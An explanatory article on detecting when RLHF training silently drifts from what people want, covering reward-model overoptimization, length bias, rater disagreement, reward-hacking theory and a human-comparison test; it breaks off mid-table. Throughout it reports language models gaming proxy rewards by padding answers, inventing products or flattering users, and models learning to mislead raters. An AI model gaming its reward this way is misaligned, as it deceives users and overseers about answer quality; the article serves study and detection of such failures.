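# Detecting silent failure of RLHF: how to tell when a preference-trained model has drifted from what people want

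## How preference training works and how it can fail unnoticed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits qualities such as tact or clarity, which people recognize more easily than they can define. OpenAI made the method well known with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

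The score is only a proxy for what people want, and training optimizes it for thousands of steps. It can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, or while they get worse. The failure is silent when routine measurements look healthy throughout. They largely did before OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model flattered its users.

### Collecting comparisons, fitting a score, training on it

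*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers take a model that has already learned to continue text and fine-tune it on example answers written by people. The fine-tuned model then produces several answers to each of many prompts, and raters say which of two answers they prefer. The developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is typically a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number.

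Raters are inconsistent, so the reward model predicts probabilities of choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of being picked; a difference of 3 would give 95%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This pair adds −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 to the loss if the rater picked A, and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if the rater picked B. In the second case, fitting moves the two scores towards each other.

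Scores of 102 and 101 would also give a 73% predicted chance that raters choose the higher-scoring answer. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a mean reward of 5.5 has no meaning by itself. A rise of 2 points means the reward model predicts that raters would choose the new answer over the old one about 88% of the time, but nobody has checked that prediction with raters.

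The last stage trains the language model, which the literature calls the policy, to earn high scores without moving too far from where it began. With x for a prompt, y for an answer, π for the policy and π₀ for the starting policy, the objective is to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL divergence measures how far the current policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀ in its distribution of answers. It is the average of ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers that the current policy produces. If the current policy is typically ten times as likely as the starting policy to give these answers, the divergence is about 2.3 (ln 10). The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is used because a policy that drifts far from its starting point may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

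Three methods recur in the literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples answers from the policy, raises the probability of those that scored better than expected, and limits how much any one update can change the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) takes gradient steps directly on the comparisons, so it needs no separate reward model. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. All three methods depend on the comparisons, so flaws in the comparisons can affect the answers whichever method is used.

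### Three rewards and two gaps

The word "reward" covers three quantities that can differ. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call them R*, R-human and R-train. R* is true preference, what people would say of an answer if they had enough time and information. Researchers approximate it with several experts working without a time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training or evaluation. R-human is rater judgement, usually one person's opinion formed under time pressure. Such raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors, and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. R-train is the proxy reward, the automatic score that training maximizes. It is learned from R-human, so it can inherit the raters' errors, and it also adds its own.

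The total error of the proxy then splits into two parts:

R-train − R* = (R-train − R-human) + (R-human − R*).

The first bracket is the reward-model gap and the second is the rater gap. Scores have no fixed zero, so the subtraction makes sense only for changes between two answers or two stages of training, measured on a common scale. If the proxy reward rises by 2.0 over a training run, rater judgement rises by 1.5, and the verdict of careful experts falls by 0.5, then the reward-model gap has widened by 0.5 and the rater gap by 2.0. A team that collects fresh ratings will find that the new model wins about 82% of comparisons against the old one and that the reward model is only slightly too optimistic. The team will probably ship the model, because its ratings cannot measure the rater gap, which accounts for most of the damage.

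The two gaps can also have opposite signs. For example, raters might like flattery while the reward model, through an accident of its training data, never learned to reward it. Fresh ratings would then show the reward model disagreeing with people, and retraining it to agree would make it worse. Even a test against expert answers can't show which remedy is needed, because it measures only the sum of the gaps. More comparisons of the same kind can narrow the reward-model gap but won't narrow the rater gap. The distinction matters in practice, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where human approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed.

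### A reward model that overpays for length

An example with invented numbers shows how the reward-model gap arises. Suppose the raters judge well, so that R-human equals R*. In their comparisons, the better answer was often somewhat longer because it contained more detail, so the reward model learned to reward length as well as detail. It gives every answer the score that the raters' judgments would justify, plus 0.01 for each word beyond 100. The penalty β is 0.05.

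| Training step | Mean length in words | Proxy reward | KL divergence | Reward minus KL penalty | Rater judgement | Win rate against the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 200 | 150 | 1.7 | 3 | 1.55 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 400 | 200 | 2.2 | 6 | 1.90 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 800 | 300 | 2.8 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.8 | 45% |

At the start, the policy's answers vary in length by chance. The longer ones score higher than expected, so PPO makes similar answers more likely. Up to step 200, the extra words add useful detail, so raters like the answers and the reward model gives them high scores. Between steps 200 and 400, the policy adds padding. Raters are indifferent to it, but the proxy reward rises by another half point. By step 800, the answers are tiresome, and raters prefer the original model's.

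The usual dashboard shows the reward, the KL divergence and the losses. The reward rises at every reading, the KL divergence grows steadily but more slowly towards the end, as one would hope, and the losses settle down. Nothing on the dashboard marks step 200, where training stopped improving the answers, and it doesn't show the last two columns of the table. Training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings better answers is called overoptimization. In this run, it began with three quarters of the training left.

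Real runs resemble the example. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports that average answer length rose consistently with the average score in the early phase of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the score gain came from length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions, and the mean answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. They then sorted answers into length bands 20 tokens wide and measured the score improvement within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on synthetic dialogue data and 53% on answers from the Stack Exchange forums.

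The 2% figure is somewhat unreliable because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same length band. A run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, put it at 15%. In both runs, most of the gain came from longer answers. The WebGPT raters favored length only slightly, and always picking the longer answer would have matched their choices 56% of the time. That slight preference became much stronger in the reward model's scores, which correlated with length at 0.72 among eight answers to the same prompt.

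It is less clear whether the longer answers were worse. AI judges preferred the trained model's WebGPT answers to the starting model's in 58% of cases. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, the resulting model's answers still won 56% of the time. They warn that AI judges may also be biased towards length, so the experiment shows what the score was rewarding but not what people would have preferred. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports a clearer case of harm. In the Chinese test pairs where its reward model disagreed most with human raters, the overscored answer was notably longer and, to varying degrees, made things up. One answer to a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is gave the wrong birth date and birthplace, yet scored well above the shorter, accurate answer.

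### Why the training dashboard cannot show the failure

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, lists what a run records by default. The metrics include the mean score from the reward model, the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the score minus the KL penalty. The run also records the policy and value losses, the entropy (how spread out the policy's choices of words are), and several measures of how much each update changed the policy. According to the page, the penalized reward should keep going up if training works as intended. Checking this is a good way to find a broken run, but a rising reward doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

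Some items on the list are computed from the proxy reward, and the rest measure the policy's behavior relative to earlier versions or the variety of its output. In other kinds of machine learning, a falling loss on held-out data is evidence of success, but the losses here are in the first group. In PPO, the value loss is the squared error of an auxiliary network that predicts future reward, so a low value loss means that the proxy reward has become predictable. The policy loss depends on how far each answer's reward exceeded that prediction. The items in the second group show how far the policy has moved from its starting point or its last update, and how varied its output is, but not whether it has become better or worse.

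Suppose one group of users likes long answers exactly as much as the reward model predicts. Another group finds them tedious, but its raters happened to see few long answers, and their comparisons led to the same reward model. If a model is trained for each group with the same prompts and random seed, the two runs will produce identical curves, because each group's preferences affect training only through comparisons made before it began. Training has succeeded for the first group and failed for the second, but no analysis of the curves could show which is which. The same reasoning applies to the rater gap.

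Training curves can give some signs of failure. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* describes a standard PPO run in which the loss converged and the reward rose, but neither human raters nor GPT-4 saw better behaviour. KL divergence, answer length and perplexity (a measure of how improbable a model finds a text) all changed markedly during the run. So gross collapse shows up in metrics that are easy to log. But the researchers identified the useful metrics by comparing policies they already knew to be good or bad, and they knew this from evidence other than the training metrics. They also found it hard to separate two models of similar ability this way. A large KL divergence alone is as consistent with a model that has learned a great deal as with one that has learned to pad its answers.

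The strict argument does not apply to measurements from outside the training loop, though these may measure something other than what people want. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* reports tracking scores on standard benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge during PPO, and stopping training if any began to fall. Such tests can catch a model that is losing skills, but a model can stay good at arithmetic and still become long-winded or servile. Hugging Face's trainer also logs sample answers at intervals, but a person who reads them is again applying rater judgement, to a tiny sample and with no fixed standard.

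*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes incidental from structural blindness. Blindness is incidental when a known monitor would catch the failure but nobody has installed it, and structural when no function of the available signals could catch it. A missing plot of answer length is incidental and can be fixed in an afternoon. The absence of fresh human judgement is structural with respect to the training signals, and fixing it requires a new source of data. Bajaj, an independent researcher, argues that RLHF runs can fail in this way but does not measure how often they do. One of her cases also shows the limits of the loss curve. A one-line error in Hugging Face's code for GRPO, a relative of PPO, corrupted the gradients while the loss kept falling, and a contributor found it by checking the code against a published specification.

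### What true preference means when raters disagree

So far R* has been a single number for each answer, which assumes that people with time and information would all agree. Often they would not, but a developer who pools their comparisons still gets one ranking. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which ranking that is. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had.

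Their opening example is an assistant that helps high-school students with college admissions and sometimes mentions the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the raters come from high-income families and find this information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while it is worth +10 to the other 20%. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. But the answer that mentions it loses four out of five comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit scores it ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 points below the answer that leaves it out. The comparisons would have come out the same if the information had been worth +1,000 to the 20%, because each comparison records only which answer a rater prefers, not by how much.

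One might conclude that pooled comparisons simply follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove something odder. With unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, an old voting rule under which an option's standing is its average rate of winning against all the others. This can depart from the average of what people want even when the majority is right about every pair. Take three answers and two groups of raters:

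| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A has by far the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to B and to C. But B gets the highest learned score, because everyone ranks it above C and those comparisons raise its score. A policy that maximizes the learned score will therefore produce B. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would score higher than B.

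If the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Careless clicking may come close to this, but differences in income, politics or expertise shift preferences for or against particular answers. A further theorem shows that, in such cases, no deterministic procedure can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many it receives.

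"True preference" among people who disagree might mean the average value, the majority's choice, or the considered view of the particular user who asked, so the Borda ranking is not necessarily wrong when it differs from the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that an average gives great weight to whoever holds the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous. The comparisons cannot determine which meaning to use, so a developer has to choose one before judging whether a model has drifted. The choice also affects testing. In the Pell Grant case, the reward model predicts the pooled raters' preferences perfectly, and new comparisons from the same pool would confirm this. Only a breakdown by group would expose the problem, which is possible only if someone recorded the groups.

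Disagreement between raters may be detectable even when the data doesn't record which criterion each rater used. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a spread of possible scores for each answer, and computed r², the share of all variation in score that the text of the answer accounts for. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. For models that represent the spread as a bell curve, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half and 0.77 on the harmlessness half, but fell to 0.53 when the two were pooled without labels. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, against under 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness half alone. The drop in r² is a sign of disagreement, but it has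 no natural threshold, because a second version of the method, which represents the spread as a set of discrete scores, gave 0.53 for the harmlessness half alone.

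## The point where a rising score stops meaning better answers

In the invented run with the padded answers, quality stopped improving at step 200 while the proxy reward kept climbing. Finding that step in a real run would take a great many human judgments, because raters would have to measure small differences in quality repeatedly during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by replacing the raters with a model. Later work mostly extends the paper's curves or tries to explain them.

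### A reward model in place of the raters

The three OpenAI researchers treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, and called it the gold reward model. Its scores determined which answer in each of 100,000 pairs was labeled as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters (6 billion in some runs) against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the resulting answers with both reward models. The proxy corresponds to the reward model in an ordinary run, where developers normally have no gold score to check it against.

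With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward on new prompts too, so scoring its answers to held-out prompts with the same reward model won't reveal the problem.

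One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy model ranked "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold. The top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on gold. Gold scores for single prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

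The pothole answer also shows how far the gold score is from true preference, since the gold model ranked it above the right answer. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. In the terms used here, their curves measure the reward-model gap, and the rater gap is zero by construction.

### The fitted curves and their peaks

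Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, because KL behaves like a squared distance. With the starting policy's score set to zero, they found that

- for best-of-n sampling, gold reward = d(a − b·d);
- for reinforcement learning, gold reward = d(a − b·log d).

The logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and each reward model. Roughly, a measures how much quality improves with the first steps away from the starting policy, and b measures how fast the returns diminish. The researchers chose the best-of-n form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training, but the alternatives the researchers tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

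Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), with height b·exp(a/b − 1).

For best-of-n sampling, KL follows directly from the number of samples: it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Taking a = 1 and b = 0.2 as an example:

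| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The first ten samples bring almost three quarters of the possible gain. The peak is also very flat, and at 60,000 samples the loss is only 7%. Best-of-n is fairly safe in this example because sampling 200 billion answers would take too much compute. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows about in proportion to training time.

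In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxy reward models, because b fell smoothly as the proxy grew while a stayed nearly the same. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical.

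In these experiments, the standard KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy where the reward model can be trusted, did not change the gold score at any given KL. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, and they ran their other reinforcement-learning experiments with no penalty.

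### Why KL divergence alone is no alarm

A developer who logs KL can stop at the gold score's predicted peak only if they know a and b. These coefficients describe the gold curve, and a developer without gold labels has only the proxy curve. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. When they fitted the best-of-n form to those scores, b came out much lower than for gold, which would put the predicted peak far too late.

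Using a and b from someone else's experiment is risky because the peak is very sensitive to them. In the example above, raising b from 0.2 to 0.25 moves the best-of-n peak from about 1,400 samples to about 150. For reinforcement learning with a = 1, raising b from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 7.4. Both constants depend on the reward model and its data, and Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how they vary with the amount of data.

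KL values also aren't directly comparable across methods. In Gao and colleagues' plots, as Lambert reads them, reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL as best-of-n. A policy can accumulate KL through changes that affect neither quality nor score, or change its behavior substantially through a small, targeted shift that adds little KL. The fitted curves extrapolated well, so a developer with gold-standard scores for a few early checkpoints could fit a and b and forecast the peak, but getting those scores requires new human labels.

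Researchers now compare remedies by the peak gold score each one reaches. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) adjust the reward to hedge against errors in the proxy and report a peak held-out gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Even with a higher peak, a developer without gold labels still can't see when the run has passed it.

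### Training directly on the comparisons

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested it for overoptimization anyway, along with IPO and SLiC, two related methods that use different loss functions on the same comparisons. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. In place of a gold score, they used the model's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 judged its summary better than the one in the dataset.

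All three methods showed the same hump, with the win rate rising and then falling as the constraint loosened and KL grew. Loosely constrained runs often did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model declined most, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not remove the hump, so padding can't be the whole explanation.

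Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The rise and fall looks robust, but the evidence doesn't settle the exact curve, so the location of an extrapolated peak is also uncertain.

DPO's training metrics were no better than PPO's for judging answer quality. A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward, β·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], whose accuracy is how often it ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between this accuracy and the win rate. The training loss did not track quality either.

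They attribute this to the comparisons leaving most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the starting policy favors neither of the first two, and the data contains one vote for the first over the second and one vote the other way. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two answers equal probability. The policy can give them 50% each, or it can give them 1% each and put 98% on the third answer, which no rater has seen. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted substantial probability onto answers absent from the data.

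### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not determine how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a formula for this from a deliberately simple model. In the model, each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the developer picks M pairs of answers to compare without knowing their rewards. A share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt.

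Two limits then apply. A policy that moves by a KL divergence of K can raise its average gold reward by at most σ√(2K). And M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so the policy can't do better than pick the best of those. Together these give

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that reach this bound up to a constant factor. In practice, this suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second limit is log 201, or about 5.3. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to 7.6 but increase the largest possible gain by only a fifth. Past this limit, the bound levels off and further KL brings no more guaranteed quality. The bound does not predict the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

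In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled M comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M reached 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than √(log M) for that proxy. The data therefore firmly supports slow, logarithmic growth, but gives much less support for the square root.

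The formula still can't serve as a stopping rule, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. If p were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the budget in the example would be 7.6 from the start. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal KL-penalized training. They did not train a policy or use human preferences, and ordinary reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-n.

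### When the score rises and quality does not

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results when the reward contains errors. It models the proxy reward as quality plus error, and shows that this depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. Extreme values are still rare in such a distribution, but less so than under a bell curve.

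They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy and has a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose the chance of an answer scoring above t is 1/t². The starting policy then produces scores above 1,000 once in a million answers. If a new policy produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least about 10, and its KL divergence is about 0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001), or less than 0.1. A policy that scored above 100,000 once in 10,000 answers would gain at least as much with a KL divergence of about 0.001. If the chance of exceeding t were instead e^−t, a light tail, scoring above 1,000 in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 10.

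If quality is itself light-tailed, the average quality of such policies approaches a value no higher than the starting policy's as the KL shrinks towards zero, while their average reward can grow without limit. The KL penalty can't prevent this because it is almost zero for these policies. A chart of average reward and KL would look excellent, but plotting the individual scores, which takes no extra work, would show that the whole gain comes from a tiny share of the answers.

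The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together in an ordinary run. Their evidence on current reward models is also reassuring. They scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They then searched for token sequences that the reward model overrates. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. A developer can also rule out the problem by capping the reward.

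A companion theorem shows that relaxing the KL penalty raises expected quality without bound if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues say that practice seems to violate the independence assumption, which may explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Gao and colleagues also considered independent error. If the proxy equaled gold reward plus independent, bell-shaped noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy and never fall. With equal variances, it would rise half a point for each extra point of proxy reward. Since the gold score did fall, they conclude that the noise has some other form or that something besides noise contributed. They mainly suspect that the policy moves into kinds of answers where the proxy's learned associations, such as longer meaning better, no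 longer hold.

### How rarely a proxy is safe to maximize

Except in trivial cases, a proxy reward that misses some of what people want can rise in expected value while the expected true reward falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves this for the set of all policies that choose answers probabilistically. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Apart from trivial cases, such as a reward that is the same for every policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

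A small example shows why the condition is so strong. Take one prompt and three answers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the answers correctly and only exaggerates how good A is. Suppose one policy always gives B, and another gives A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time. The first policy is better, with a true average of 1 against 0.8, but training against the proxy would favor the second, because the proxy averages are 1 and 1.2. Since averages are linear in the probabilities, any disagreement about the relative sizes of the gaps between answers produces some pair of mixtures that the two rewards rank in opposite order. A reward model could therefore pick the better answer in every comparison and still rank the worse policy higher.

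The theorem assumes a rich set of policies, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates as a set that contains an open set, meaning some policy and every small variation around it. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, provided the policies' patterns of behavior do not all lie on one line (a condition the 2026 paper adds as a correction). In the example, a developer choosing only between "always A", "always B" and "always C" could safely trust the proxy. Gradient training adjusts probabilities continuously, so it is much closer to the open-set case than to the finite one.

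The definition is also very strict, since a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training never goes near either one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it counts as hackable if fully optimizing it leaves the true reward below the reference policy's. This comes closer to the harm people worry about, but it identifies the problem late. In the best-of-n example, it would allow everything up to d = 5, twice the distance at which the answers were best.

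### Failure has several shapes

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared successive checkpoints and found a less regular pattern than a smooth hump with one turning point. Abahana trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, on prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, using PPO with several KL penalties, DPO, and a variant of PPO that penalizes uncertain rewards. At each checkpoint, two AI judges, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, rated the helpfulness of answers to 64 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. Abahana classified each transition between checkpoints by whether the proxy reward and the Claude judge's score went up or down, first for the averages and then for each prompt.

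| Class | Proxy reward | Judge's score | Checkpoint averages | Single prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | up | up | 7 | 100 |
| Reward hacking | up | down | 4 | 127 |
| Optimization collapse | down | down | 5 | 99 |
| Proxy under-alignment | down | up | 6 | 122 |
| Conservative stagnation | unchanged | unchanged | 0 | 748 |
| Mixed | only one changed | only one changed | 9 | 724 |
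| Total | | | 31 | 1,920 |

Only reward hacking is silent, because the proxy score rises while the judge's score falls. In collapse, both scores fall, so the problem shows up on an ordinary dashboard. Proxy under-alignment causes a false alarm, since a developer may stop the run when the proxy score drops even though the judge's score is rising. Over half of the stagnant cases come from DPO and from reference models without reinforcement learning. Where both scores moved on a single prompt, they moved in the same direction in 199 of 448 cases, so the proxy's direction was a poor guide to the judge's in these runs.

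In one case of reward hacking, the earlier checkpoint answered a prompt about tax software by naming H&R Block and TurboTax, while the later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which do not appear to exist. The proxy reward rose from −0.38 to −0.20, but the judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4. Such cases were most common under PPO with no KL penalty, where they made up 14% of single-prompt transitions. In 3 of 12 training settings, individual prompts showed reward hacking but no checkpoint average did.

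The two judges moved in opposite directions in 14 of the 31 checkpoint transitions but in only 75 of the 1,920 single-prompt ones. Abahana calls this evaluator gaming, but the name is too strong, because tiny shifts in an average are enough to produce it. The checkpoint classes also depend on tiny shifts. If changes smaller than 0.1 count as no change, all four cases of reward hacking in the averages disappear, while 105 of the 127 single-prompt cases remain.

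Abahana also trained a classifier to predict, from measurements at one checkpoint, which prompts would show reward hacking at the next. It caught 79% of them, but five out of six of its warnings were false, and its fitting data included the same prompts and training runs. The study has no human ratings, no repeated runs with different random seeds, and only one rating per judge and answer, so some of the smaller changes are probably noise. The frequencies are weak evidence about larger models. The comparison of averages with single prompts is more useful, because any developer who scores a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint can repeat it.

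## Fresh human comparisons on the trained model's answers

A developer without gold labels can still collect new human labels. The most direct test of the reward-model gap is to show raters the trained policy's answers and check whether they choose as the reward model predicts. Some training recipes skip this step to save money. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, uses an open reward model and collects no new human labels. It tracks reward-model scores on held-out prompts every five steps, but overoptimization also raises those scores.

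### Running the test

1. Draw a random sample of prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy trained on, in roughly the mix that users send.
2. Save checkpoints at regular intervals and have each one answer every prompt with the same sampling settings. Score the answers with the reward model.
3. Pair each checkpoint's answer with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. Also pair up answers that the same checkpoint gave to the same prompt.
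4. Remove anything that identifies the source, randomize which answer appears on the left, and mix the pairs from all checkpoints in one queue. Otherwise, if raters become stricter in the second week, the later checkpoints will look worse.
5. Add some pairs from the original training comparisons. If the new raters often disagree with the old labels on these, the raters or their instructions have changed, which could look like a fault in the reward model.

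The ratings give a win rate, which is the share of comparisons with the starting model that a checkpoint wins, counting each tie as half a win. They also give on-policy accuracy, which is the share of pairs of answers from the same checkpoint in which raters picked the answer that the reward model scored higher. These pairs matter because PPO and GRPO learn from differences in score among the current policy's answers.

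Calibration concerns the size of the score differences. The Bradley–Terry formula turns each difference into a predicted probability that raters will prefer the higher-scored answer, so the developer can group pairs by predicted probability and count how often raters did prefer it. Suppose the prediction was about 88% for a group of 400 pairs, but raters chose the higher-scored answer in only 248, or 62%. The group's calibration gap is 26 points. Averaging the gaps over all groups, weighted by the number of pairs in each, gives the expected calibration error.

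Accuracy and calibration can each mislead when read alone. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, point out that a predictor that always outputs the average rate has a calibration error of zero. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would predict 50% for every pair. If the answers in each pair were in random order, it would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which answer was better. Accuracy can also fall when nothing is wrong. Late in training, a policy's answers to the same prompt may be so similar that raters split 55 to 45, and even a perfect reward model would agree with them only 55% of the time. This low accuracy is harmless if the reward model predicts 55% for those pairs, but not if it predicts 88%.

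### What the readings mean

In the invented run with the padded answers, the proxy reward started at 1.0 and reached 1.7, 2.2 and 2.8 at the three later checkpoints. If every answer had its checkpoint's average score, the reward model would predict these win rates:

| Training step | Predicted win rate against the start | Actual win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67% | 55% | 12 points |
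| 400 | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
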